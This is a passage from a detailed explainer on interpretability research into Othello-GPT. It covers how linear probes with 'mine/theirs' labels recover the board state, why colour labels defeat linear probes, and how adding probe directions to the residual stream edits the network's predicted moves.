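The coordinate m·x becomes −s(m·x), and the rest of the vector stays the same. Setting s = 1 reflects the vector, turning "mine" into "theirs" at equal strength, while s = 0 sets the coordinate to zero. He then let the remaining layers run without further changes.

The first attempt, with s = 1, shifted the network's predictions towards the moves that were legal on the altered board. The change was along only one of 512 dimensions, at one layer, for one move. Li and colleagues had repeated their change in every later layer to stop the old colour from coming back.

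Later attempts worked less well. The value of s mattered a lot, and Nanda tried values from 0 to 16. The first time the method did not really work, he got good results by making the change after layer 3 instead. When he flipped two discs, on F5 and F6, to make G6 illegal, the network's prediction moved in the right direction, but the effect was weaker and more fragile.

Even in successful cases, the newly legal moves usually got lower scores than the moves that had been legal all along. In an ordinary game the network gives each legal move in his examples a log probability of about −2 (a probability of about 14%) and each illegal one about −11 (about 0.002%). He argued that raising a move from −11 to −4 would still be a major effect, since its probability would go up about 1,100 times, to almost 2%. The move would rank below the other legal moves but far above the illegal ones, so it would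 count as a correct prediction under Li and colleagues' measure, which checks only the ranking.

Nanda suggested several reasons for the imperfections:

- **The probe was not ideal.** He had trained it on layer 6 and used it at layer 4, and he had trained it on one player's moves only.
- **Scaling may be the wrong operation.** Multiplying a coordinate that happens to be small leaves it small. Setting it to a fixed value might work better.
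- **The network does not finish the board at a single layer.** If layer 4 already uses part of the board from layer 3, a change after layer 4 comes too late for that part.
- **Dropout encourages redundancy.** The network may store a disc's colour along more than one direction, and the edit changes only one.

He did not test these explanations separately, so they remain guesses. He said he had not cherry-picked the examples, which were the first few he tried, and that all of them worked to some degree. But he called the interventions the weakest part of the investigation because they were case studies. He couldn't think of a principled way to evaluate them at scale, and he was running out of time. His proposed follow-up work included running the 2022 benchmark of natural and unnatural boards, and the workshop paper later that year included a version of that test.

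A handful of examples can show that an edit along one direction can change which moves the network treats as legal, but not how often such edits fail or whether they work as well as the gradient method. In March 2023, the evidence was therefore strong for the claim that a linear probe can read the board, which rested on thousands of positions, and weaker for the claim that the network uses the same directions to choose its moves.

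### What Nanda concluded

Nanda thought he had settled whether the representation was linear. He suspected that the nonlinear probes of 2022 had combined two linear features, one for whose turn it was and one for whose disc was on the square, to get the disc's colour. This would also explain why the earlier interventions worked.

The relative labels also made sense in retrospect. The rules are the same for both players, so if every disc on the board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's. A network that has to predict moves for both can use the same neurons on every turn if it stores the discs relative to the player about to move. In The Inside View, Nanda contrasted this with how he would track the board himself, by updating it after each move. Absolute colours suit that method because each move changes only a few labels, whereas with relative labels every disc that a move does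 not flip switches between "mine" and "theirs". But a transformer has to work out the board for all the moves in parallel, so it gains nothing from keeping the labels constant between turns. After finishing the work, Nanda noticed that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about networks that play Go.

Nanda thought the most important result was what he called moderate evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. He stressed that the outcome had been in doubt, since the 2022 results also fitted a nonlinear code. Olah and Wattenberg, who both knew the area well, had disagreed, which supports his point. Olah correctly predicted an underlying linear representation, and Wattenberg later wrote the workshop paper with Nanda. In that paper, Nanda and his colleagues thank Olah for pointing out what the results implied for the hypothesis.

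The linear representation hypothesis made a correct prediction against the published evidence, which counts for a lot. But it does not specify which features a network will have, so when a linear probe fails, a supporter can always blame the labels and look for better ones. The Othello case is more than an excuse for a failed probe because the new labels were simple, one pair of directions per square was enough, and changing a coordinate changed the network's moves. One reason to call the evidence moderate is that it comes from a single small network trained on a single game.

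Nanda was more reserved about language models. He thought the simpler methods slightly strengthened the case that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn a model of the process behind its data. He explicitly left the question of whether large language models do so in practice to experiments on those models. One section of his write-up is headed "This is not about world models".

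His main reason was that training rewards Othello-GPT unusually strongly for representing the board, since its only task is to predict legal moves and the board is all the information that task requires. With two directions for each of 64 squares, the board takes up as many as 128 of the 512 dimensions of the residual stream, which is a large share. A language model has to track many other things, and rough rules of thumb may often be good enough. The championship version of Othello-GPT already seemed to have a much worse model of the board than the synthetic one.

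Nanda gave the example of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. People were discussing whether it could play legal chess moves, and he said he was agnostic about whether it had a stored board. Chess pieces don't change colour, so a model can often find where a piece stands by looking up the last move that mentions it. Legal moves alone would therefore be weak evidence of a stored board. Illegal moves would not rule one out, since the stored board might be only one of several mechanisms competing to predict the next word.

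*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. This extends the finding to other architectures and larger models. Because the training data were still Othello games, the result does not show whether models trained on ordinary text build such representations, a question Nanda had left open.

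## Why the choice of labels decides whether a linear probe works

If you know whose turn it is, you can convert a disc's colour into "mine" or "theirs" and back again, so the two sets of labels carry the same information. But a linear probe can read only the "mine" or "theirs" labels. Colour is the product of whose turn it is and whose disc it is, and a weighted sum cannot compute that product.

### Colour as a product

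For one occupied square, define three numbers:

- t is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is.
- m is +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs".
- c is +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white.

Then c = t × m in all four possible cases:

| To move | Disc | t | m | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | theirs | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
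| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

In the opening from Rose, White plays f6 on move 2 and the disc stays white for the rest of the example. The disc is "theirs" while Black chooses move 3 and "mine" while White chooses move 4. If the network stores m along some direction, its activation vector moves from one side to the other on every turn, but a probe for colour has to output "white" each time. A weighted sum can only do this by giving that direction no weight, which discards the information. Nanda called the case "a pathological example for linear probes".

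Covariance makes this precise. It measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and if c has zero covariance with both m and t, the best least-squares fit of c from the two is a constant. Write E for the average over positions. Assume that each player is to move half of the time, so E[t] = 0, that t is independent of m, and that the disc is "mine" as often as "theirs", so E[m] = 0. Since t² = m² = 1:

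E[c] = E[t]·E[m] = 0

cov(c, m) = E[t·m²] − E[c]·E[m] = E[t] = 0

cov(c, t) = E[t²·m] − E[c]·E[t] = E[m] = 0

The Othello probes used logistic regression, not least squares, but the result is the same. When the bias and weights are all zero, the derivatives of the logistic loss with respect to the bias, the weight on m and the weight on t are proportional to E[c], E[c·m] and E[c·t], which are all zero. Because the loss is convex, this point is its minimum. The best linear probe on m and t therefore gives every disc a 50% chance of being black.

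The assumption that E[m] = 0 is only roughly true, because the opponent has just placed a disc and flipped at least one. Suppose the opponent leads by d discs and the player to move then flips k. After that move, the player leads by 1 + 2k − d, so the lead of whoever has just moved averages k + ½ over the two positions. If moves flip two discs on average, the opponent's typical lead is 2.5 discs out of about 34. A probe that always guessed the colour of the player who had just moved would then be right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

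All this depends on mixing the two players' turns. On Black's turns t is always +1, so c = m, and on White's turns c = −m. In both cases a direction for m is also a direction for colour, up to sign, which is why Nanda's odd and even probes both worked with ordinary colour labels and pointed in opposite directions. When a single probe trains on all moves, the two relationships cancel.

### Four points in a plane

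The same result can be shown geometrically. With t on the horizontal axis and m on the vertical axis, the four cases are the corners of a square. Black discs are at the top right and bottom left, and white discs are at the other two corners.

A linear classifier computes a score s = a·t + b·m + d and predicts "black" when s is positive. To be right everywhere, s must be positive at both black corners, where it equals a + b + d and −a − b + d. These add up to 2d, so d must be positive. At the white corners, s equals a − b + d and −a + b + d, and neither can be positive. These also add up to 2d, so d cannot be positive. Therefore no choice of a, b and d classifies all four corners correctly.

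A line can get three of the four corners right, as the score t + m − 1 does, which is wrong only for a black disc on White's turn. But that corner is three times as far from the line as the others, so the probe is most confident where it is wrong. This error adds more to the training loss than the three correct corners remove, so training does not favor such a line.

Two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem exactly:

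c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

When m and t are both +1, the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so c = 1. When both are −1, the outputs are reversed and c is still 1. When m and t differ, they sum to 0, so both units output 0 and c = −1. If the network represents an empty square as m = 0, the formula gives c = 0, so the same two units also separate the third label.

### What the nonlinear probe may have learned

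Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes of 2022 combined these two features, the turn and the disc's owner. He described the combination as an XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It is the product above with truth values in place of +1 and −1.

Whose turn it is should be easy for the network to represent. If nobody passes, it depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, and the network adds a learned vector to each move to mark its place in the sequence. As a starter project, Nanda suggested averaging these vectors separately over even and odd places and taking the difference as the "I am playing white" direction.

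No published work seems to have tested the conjecture on the 2022 probes. One could check whether their hidden units respond to a sum of the two features, or reverse the turn coordinate in an activation vector and see whether every disc on the board the probe predicts changes colour while the empty squares stay empty.

If the nonlinear probe has to read m and t and then combine them, it should do no better than a linear probe that only reads m. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) gives some indirect support for this. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network on synthetic games and put linear probes on every layer. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth, and stayed there. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues were less accurate at every layer, rising from 88.7% to a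 peak of 98.3%. However, the two networks were trained separately, and a nonlinear probe could do worse for other reasons.

The success of the 2022 interventions is harder to explain. If the probe computes t × m, gradient descent can change a disc's colour by changing m for that square or by changing t, which all the squares share. Changing t would reverse the colour of every disc on the board. The edited networks predicted the right moves almost every time, so the gradient must mostly have changed m. That would make sense if the network stores t with a much longer vector than m, because a step of a given size would then change t by a smaller fraction. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by measuring the two lengths.

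### Why the linear probe still got 80%

If the best linear readout of colour is a coin flip, it may seem strange that the 2022 linear probes classified up to 79.6% of squares correctly. Most of that accuracy comes from occupancy. Let y(i, s) be 1 if move i was on square s and 0 otherwise. For any square outside the centre,

occupied(s) = y(1, s) + y(2, s) + … + y(59, s)

which is a plain sum, and it never exceeds 1 because nobody can play on a full square. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate empty from full squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the network's first set of attention heads.

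The move list also gives a simple guess at each disc's colour. If you put a plus sign on Black's moves in this sum and a minus sign on White's, it shows who placed each disc. A disc starts in the colour of the player who placed it and each flip reverses it, so the guess is right whenever the number of flips is even. After the six moves of Rose's opening, it is right for five of the six discs placed and wrong only for f5, which has flipped once. If you also assume that the four centre discs keep their starting colours, the guess is right for three of them, including e5, which has flipped four times.

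Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a paper on how to interpret probe scores, provides the numbers to put this together. In Garg's sample of random games, 46% of squares are empty, and a classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores flips gets the state of 64% of the occupied squares right. So:

- perfect occupancy and a coin flip for colour: 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.50 = 0.73
- perfect occupancy and a guess from placement: 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64 ≈ 0.8

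The 2022 probes on the random network came close to the first figure, which is the baseline. The best linear probe on the trained network matched the second. A probe could therefore reach 80% accuracy without any information about flips.

That doesn't prove that the probe was reading placement. Later studies measured lower accuracy for the black/white linear probe, at 74.9% to 75.8% for Hazineh and colleagues and 74.5% for Garg. It is unclear why the 2022 figure is higher. If a probe with 74.5% accuracy identified every empty and occupied square correctly, it would get the colour right on only 53% of occupied squares, close to the 50% that the derivation predicts.

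The attention heads may explain why so little placement information reaches such a probe. Hazineh and colleagues found that many heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, or only to the opponent's. In the third layer, nearly all heads did one or the other. So the network seems to gather moves relative to the player about to move from the start. A linear probe for black and white then has the same trouble reading who placed a disc as reading who owns it, since both have to be multiplied by t.

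### Garg's re-test

In October 2026 Garg re-examined four well-known probing results, including this one, on the grounds that a probe's score means little without a reference point. The method sets a floor, the accuracy one can reach from a simple description of the input without the network, and a ceiling, the accuracy that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

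U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling in Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg set the floor using three descriptions of the game, each containing the previous one. None of them involves computing flips.

| Description | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and location of the square | 62% | 62% |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the last move | 66% | 66% |
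| Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who, and how long ago | 80% | 81% |

The last description gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A probe can improve on that baseline only by capturing the effects of flips, which are the difficult part of tracking an Othello board.

Garg ran the network that Li and colleagues had released on 1,000 new random games. Its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions, and in 98.67% of positions after a pass. The move list does not mark passes, so the network apparently does not rely only on whether the number of moves is odd or even to determine whose turn it is. The probes used eight random positions from each game, with 60% of the games for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and 20% for testing.

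Garg also ran a version in which everything is linear, including the floor, so that the comparison is like for like:

| | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear floor from disc placement | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Linear probe on the network | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Share of headroom recovered (U) | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| Linear probe on placement alone | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear probe on placement and activations together | 76.7% | 98.9% |

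With colour labels, the probe on the network's activations does worse than a linear classifier that doesn't use the network. With relative labels, the probe recovers 93% of the headroom. As a second check, the last two rows show the effect of adding the activations to a probe that already has the placement features. The activations add nothing for colour labels (−0.1 points) but 18 points for relative labels.

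The two linear floors probably differ for the same reason the two probes do. Garg's features record whether each disc was placed by the player about to move or by the opponent, so a linear classifier can't properly convert them to black or white. The 80% and 81% floors come from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can represent the product. Against these stronger floors, the linear probe's share is −0.30 for colour and 0.92 for relative labels.

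The black/white probe's result depends heavily on the choice of floor, so Garg recommends reporting several nested floors. Measured against the simplest description, the probe recovers 33% of the headroom, which looks like partial success. The relative probe's result is much more robust, with 92% to 96% recovered whichever of these floors is used. Garg points out that a floor that approximated some of the flips would be higher than any of these and would lower the share recovered.

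Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89.2%, or 45% of the headroom above disc placement. This should not count against the 2022 paper, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original work, and describes the accuracies as lower bounds. By the same formula, the nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues trained, with a reported accuracy of 98.3%, recovered roughly 90% of what the flips contribute. Their evidence that the network tracks the board therefore still holds, though Garg's method does not test whether the network uses the information.

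### Is the dispute only about words?

The workshop paper by Nanda and colleagues raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to call a representation linear or nonlinear. Suppose that a network models the physical world, and that when it computes the gravitational force between two objects, one neuron's value is the square of the distance between them. This looks like a nonlinear representation of distance. But Newton's law uses the squared distance:

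F = G·M₁·M₂ / r²

So one could just as well call the neuron in Wattenberg's example a linear representation of r², the quantity the calculation needs. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They also describe their results as adding to those of Li and colleagues without contradicting them.

The disagreement is partly about wording. In the same activations, no single direction separates black discs from white ones over all turns, but one direction per square separates "mine" from "theirs".

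But the analogy understates how much the labels matter in Othello. Distance and squared distance rise together, so a linear probe trained on the "wrong" one would still do well, and a researcher might never notice the mistake. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line relating r to r² explains 94% of the variance. Under the assumptions above, a straight line relating c to m explains none. Also, r determines r², but a disc's relative label doesn't determine its colour unless one also knows whose turn it is.

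Nanda got a linear probe to work without changing the labels, which is a better reason to think that the dispute was about facts. His odd probe kept the colour labels of 2022 and differed mainly in that it trained only on Black's turns. If the network had used a nonlinear code for colour, that restriction would not have helped. So Li and colleagues made a false prediction about the activations when they inferred that the board had no simple linear form.

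Another way to choose between labels is to check which variable the rest of the network uses. In the gravity example, squared distance is the natural description if later neurons combine the stored value directly with the masses, and distance is if they take its square root first. The answer might be unclear when different parts of the network use the value differently, but it isn't just a matter of taste. In Othello-GPT, relative labels make both neuron 1393 and edits simpler to describe. The edit that makes a white disc black points in opposite directions on Black's and White's turns, whereas the edit from "theirs" to "mine" points in the same direction on every turn.

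An accurate linear probe does not show that the network uses the board representation to predict moves. Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the board even in single-layer networks, but editing it did not change the predicted moves as expected. In their eight-layer network, edits worked mostly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were about as accurate as in any other layer.

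A linear probe also doesn't show how the directions for different squares are related. It has 192 directions, one for each label of each square, and learns each one separately. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector per square, one vector per label and a rule for combining them. It reached the same 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, and they could recover the linear probe's directions from it. They suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. In their label vectors, the main axis separates empty from occupied squares, and the next separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. But they trained the probe on relative labels, so this is not independent evidence that the network uses those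 labels rather than black and white.

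## The December 2023 workshop paper

In September 2023, six months after the blog post, Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg released a preprint. It appeared that December in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Singapore on analysing and interpreting neural networks that process language.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Nanda discovered the linear representation, showed that simple vector arithmetic was enough to change the board, led a first version of the experiments and write-ups, and advised throughout. Lee led the writing of the paper, ran every experiment in it, and made three findings that go beyond the post: how the network marks empty squares, a direction for discs that have just flipped, and signs that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves late in the game. Wattenberg helped edit the paper and contributed the analogy with squared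 distance.

Wattenberg helped write both the workshop paper and the 2022 paper whose claim it corrected, which had six authors. He had expected the representation to be nonlinear.

The preprint's reference list includes two informal posts by other people, one on reading predictions out of a model's intermediate layers and one on steering GPT-2 with added vectors, but not Nanda's own post from March. The closest the preprint comes to citing that post is the phrase "initial version" in the contribution statement.

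### One probe for all moves

The paper redid the post's experiments in a form that other researchers could compare with the 2022 results:

| | Blog post | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
| Probes | Separate ones for odd moves, even moves and all moves | One per layer, for all moves |
| Layers | Trained after layer 6, then reused at others | All eight |
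| Moves | All but the first five and last five | All |
| Test of accuracy | 100 games, middle moves only | Held-out games, with baselines |
| Intervention | Reverse one coordinate at one layer | Add a probe direction at several layers |
| Test of intervention | A few examples, with the scale set by hand | 1,000 cases |

The workshop paper's tables number layers from 1, as the ICLR paper does, so layer 6 in the post is layer 7 in the workshop paper.

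Nanda had already written in the post that a single probe with the labels flipped on alternate moves would have been cleaner. Such a probe has one set of directions per square for the whole game, so nobody has to swap the meanings of "black" and "white" between turns. The paper uses "yours" for what the post calls "theirs".

Accuracy rose through the network and peaked at 99.6%, or about one wrong square in every four positions on the 64-square board. Linear probes with black, white and empty as labels reached only about 75% on the same network, or 16 wrong squares per position. The best nonlinear probes of 2022 got about one square wrong per position, so linear probes with suitable labels were more accurate than nonlinear ones.

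Hazineh and colleagues, who trained their own eight-layer network, published similar figures a month after the preprint. Their accuracies by layer are below, together with those of the 2022 linear probes:

| Layer | Black/white/empty, Li and colleagues | Black/white/empty, Hazineh and colleagues | Mine/yours/empty, Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
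| 3 | 79.6 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The workshop paper's 75% agrees with the lower of the two columns for colour labels. Nanda and colleagues probed the network that Li and colleagues had released, so the difference must come from how the teams trained or tested their probes.

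The choice of positions does not seem to explain the 80% accuracy. A probe that detects which squares are occupied but guesses their colour scores higher on early positions, where more squares are empty. It would need positions with only about 26 discs on average to reach 80%. The 2022 positions averaged about 34, so they were not unusually early.

The way they split the data may also explain the discrepancy. They randomly assigned individual pairs of activation and label to the training and validation sets, so positions from one game could appear in both. This generally makes a test easier, but a linear probe has only 1,536 weights per square and little capacity to memorise games. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but it doesn't affect the main comparison, since both 75% and 80% are far below 99.6%.

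### "Do not contradict"

Nanda and colleagues presented their results as a supplement to the 2022 paper. They wrote that the new results "do not contradict" the earlier ones, and in the abstract they described the linear board as "closely related" to the nonlinear one.

That is true of the 2022 measurements, but not of the conclusion that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

In their discussion, Nanda and colleagues attribute the error to "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. A model need not use the labels black and white, even if they seem obvious to a person. This warning applies to probes in general, including successful ones.

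In an appendix on probing, the three authors write that they expect their findings on linear probes "to generalize to larger language models", but they offer no experiment on such models. Nanda had been more cautious in his post, where he left open what Othello showed about language models and called extrapolation from a toy network speculative.

### Adding a vector

The interventions were the weakest part of the post by Nanda's own account, and the paper's largest improvement is here. The edit itself became simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, the researchers take the probe's directions for that square, w_mine, w_yours and w_empty, and add the first of them to the residual stream x:

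x′ = x + α w_mine

The number α sets the strength of the push. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" then goes up by

α (w_mine · w_mine − w_yours · w_mine)

which doesn't depend on x. Every position gets the same push.

The paper's method adds a fixed amount to the coordinate, whereas the post's method reversed the coordinate's sign. Suppose that two of the opponent's discs have coordinates of −0.2 and −2 along the "mine" direction. Reversing the signs gives 0.2 and 2, so the first disc hardly counts as "mine". Adding 3 to both gives 2.8 and 1, which are clearly positive. Nanda wrote in the post that he suspected sign reversal had this weakness.

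Unlike the 2022 method, this needs no optimisation loop, because the directions come straight from the trained probe.

Nanda and colleagues tested it on the same kind of benchmark as Li and colleagues, with 1,000 cases and the same count of illegal and missing moves:

| Method | Average errors per board |
|---|---|
| Null intervention | 2.72 |
| Gradient editing through a nonlinear probe (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 |
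| Vector addition with a linear probe (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 |

Errors on this measure come in pairs, so an average of 0.10 means that the network's top moves were exactly right on at least 95% of the boards. The simple method matched gradient editing, the more complicated one. Its small lead, about 50 wrongly included moves against 60 over 1,000 boards, could easily be due to chance.

The measure uses only the ranking of moves, so it can't show whether newly legal moves still got lower scores than the others, as they had in Nanda's examples.

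The researchers also used the "empty" direction to erase discs:

x′ = x + α w_empty

Pushing the residual stream this way erases a disc from the network's representation of the board, and the predicted moves again changed to match. This is a demanding test because discs never leave the board in Othello. After n moves without a pass there are always n + 4 discs, so a board with one disc missing cannot occur at that point in any game, and the network had no such examples to learn from.

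### Why one layer was not enough

The post's most striking example was an edit at a single layer that changed the network's moves. In the paper, Nanda and colleagues systematically compared edits at different sets of layers and found that editing one layer did not work as a general method. The network changed its predictions only if they intervened at enough layers. Li and colleagues had run into the same problem when a disc's old colour reappeared one layer after their edit.

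Nanda and colleagues suggest that information from earlier layers may remain available after the edit, or that the network may show what other researchers call the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model compensate for a change made earlier.

The post had raised a third possibility, that dropout had led the network to store each disc's colour along several directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test of this. After layer 5, a linear probe trained on 50,000 games reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 others. The researchers then removed the part of the activations along the probe's directions for a square and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, the same as guessing among three labels.

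The 33% is probably an average that gives the three states equal weight. The most common state usually accounts for more than a third of the cases, so a probe that always gave that answer should beat 33% in a plain count. If the figure is such an average, it is good evidence against a spare copy at that layer. The returning colour then more likely comes from the vectors of earlier moves, which the edit does not touch, or from layers that compute the board again.

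Adding probe directions has since become a standard way to edit Othello-GPT, and adding several vectors can change several squares at once. Lee and colleagues use this method in their 2026 work on the structure of the probe. They first scale each direction to length 1, so that α alone determines the size of the edit. They also test only boards that could occur in a legal game and whose legal moves differ from the original ones, so that an edit cannot pass merely because the legal moves stayed the same.

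### How the first layer marks a square as played

Once each label has a direction, a researcher can check which parts of the network write to it. Lee's simplest answer concerns empty squares. An attention head gives each earlier move a weight, multiplies that move's vector by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted results to the current move's residual stream. In the first layer, an earlier move's vector is little more than its embedding, so one can calculate, without running any games, what that layer's heads write when they attend to a move on a given square.

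Nanda and colleagues compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so chance does not explain this value. When the heads attend to a move on f5, their output roughly encodes that f5 is not empty.

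Occupancy is a sum over the earlier moves, so the attention heads can compute it by addition. This explains why a linear probe could read it almost perfectly before any MLP had run.

Nanda had guessed that the middle-layer neurons that seemed to mark empty squares were actually raising the scores of moves. Lee's result also supports this guess, since the network doesn't need to compute occupancy that late.

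The colour of a disc is harder to compute, but the heads that attend only to "my" moves or only to "your" moves provide a start. If a head restricted to my moves attends to a move on f5, then I placed that disc, and it is mine unless a later move flipped it. The head can select my moves without information about the board, because the players alternate and each move's vector includes its place in the sequence.

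Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their own network by type. In layer 4, about 87% were "mine" heads and most of the rest were "theirs" heads. In layers 7 and 8, near the output, about a quarter or more of the heads attended mainly to the first move, which carries very little information about the position, and some in layer 8 attended mainly to the latest moves. The post *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model* also describes most heads in Othello-GPT as belonging to one player or the other.

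### The "flipped" direction

A disc has the colour it was placed with only if it has been flipped an even number of times, so the network has to account for flips. Lee found that it represents them explicitly. A linear probe can detect from the residual stream whether the latest move flipped the disc on a given square.

This information has a direct connection to the relative labels. Suppose Black has just moved, so that White is about to play. Any disc that Black flipped was white before and is black now, which makes it "theirs" from White's point of view. If Black had not flipped it, it would still be white, and therefore "mine". So for a disc that was on the board before the latest move and belonged to the opponent of the player who made it:

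| Latest move | Label for the next player |
|---|---|
| flipped the disc | theirs |
| did not flip the disc | mine |

A network that has the previous board state can compute the new labels by swapping "mine" and "theirs" everywhere except on the flipped discs. A "flipped" direction would be useful for this method, but its existence doesn't prove that Othello-GPT works this way, since the model computes the boards for all moves in parallel.

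Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the direction by intervening on it as they had on the colours. The average error fell from 1.686 with the null intervention to 0.486, a reduction of 71%, compared with 96% for the colour directions. Errors could remain on as many as a quarter of the boards.

So the direction has a causal role, but a weaker one. A plausible reason is that the flips are only one input to the colours. If later layers use the colour directions, an edit to "flipped" can change the moves only to the extent that some layer after the edit still computes colours from flips, so editing after that step would do little.

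### When the moves come before the board

If the network always computed legal moves from its representation of the board, that representation should be complete before the legal moves are computed. To test this, Lee compared two layers for each position: the earliest at which the probe got every square right, and the earliest at which the network had the legal moves.

To read moves from an intermediate layer, he applied the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into move scores. This gives a sensible answer surprisingly early:

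| After layer | Top move illegal (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.1 |

The same matrix gave an illegal top move 85.6% of the time when applied to a randomly initialised network. Othello-GPT therefore has a rough list of moves after one layer, and each later layer improves it. Its representation of the board improves alongside the list. Nanda and colleagues call this layer-by-layer improvement iterative refinement. The probes' directions are similar from layer to layer, which is why Nanda's probe from one layer had worked at others.

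Near the start of a game, the network sometimes finished computing the board and the moves at the same layer. Since there are few possible openings, it may have memorised them. Near the end, it sometimes finished computing the moves before the board.

This comparison sets a stricter standard for the board than for the moves. If a probe gets each square right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 64 right in only 53% of positions. An error on one irrelevant corner disc could therefore make the board seem to be computed later than it is. Lee tried two looser criteria, one requiring 90% of the squares to be right and the other requiring only a "minimum set", the squares that make each legal move playable. Under both, the network still computed some late moves before the board.

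Nanda and colleagues think a simpler method may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and any empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The network might combine "this square is empty" with something like "my discs surround it", without using the rest of the board. They call this the multiple circuits hypothesis, meaning that separate parts of the network can produce the same predictions in different ways.

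They also checked whether the network stops using the board at that stage. On 1,000 positions more than 30 moves into the game, vector addition still reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network evidently still uses the board in most of these positions. But the sample covers the whole second half of the game, so the test is weaker evidence about the last few moves, where a shortcut would be most useful.

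Probe accuracy also falls near the end of the game. The network may stop computing the full board when it can find the moves without it, or it may have learned a shortcut because it has trouble computing the board after so many moves. Lee's experiments can't show which explanation is right, and Nanda and colleagues leave the question open. Nanda's post could not have found this effect because it left out the last five moves of each game.

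Researchers still probe for the board state at the layers where these experiments suggest probes are most reliable. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a paper on detecting rule violations in Othello-GPT, uses the residual stream after layer 5 because the probe is highly accurate there.

### Smaller networks

The post examined a single network, but for the workshop paper Dean Hazineh, Zechen Zhang and Jeffrey Chiu, all at Harvard, trained a series of networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. The paper appeared at the SoLaR workshop of NeurIPS 2023, another major machine-learning conference.

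In a longer project write-up, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang credit Nanda with first observing the linear board representation and say that this directly influenced their work. A footnote explains that their single probe with relative labels is equivalent to Nanda's separate probes for odd and even moves. The workshop version gives the post less credit. It describes the post as showing the potential for a linear encoding, but "without an interpretable representation", although the post's central finding was an interpretable feature, "this square has my piece".

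Even the smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and the larger ones did so more than 99% of the time. Linear probes with relative labels worked on all of them. Probe accuracy after a given layer was about the same whatever the size of the network, so probes could read the board about as accurately from the first layer of a one-layer network as from the first layer of an eight-layer one.

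Hazineh and colleagues also designed a more ambitious intervention than flipping one disc:

1. Take a partial game and choose two different legal next moves, A and B.
2. Run the network on the game with move B.
3. At one layer, use the probe to replace the board after B with the board after A. Gradient descent finds an activation vector that gives the probe's scores for the new board.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the scores for the following move with those the network gives when it really receives move A.

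The boards after A and B can differ on many squares, so this tests whether the network can use a whole new position. Success was measured by the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, averaged over 50 games. In networks with four or eight layers, the edit worked best about halfway through the layers and early in the game. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the one with eight layers and eight heads, so even a small network can form a board representation that affects its output. Chiu and colleagues warn that some of the variation with game length may come from the cosine similarity measure and not from the network.

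Hazineh and colleagues propose that edits in the last two layers failed because the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses the information from there. This agrees with the 2022 finding that an intervention in the deepest layers comes too late to change the moves.

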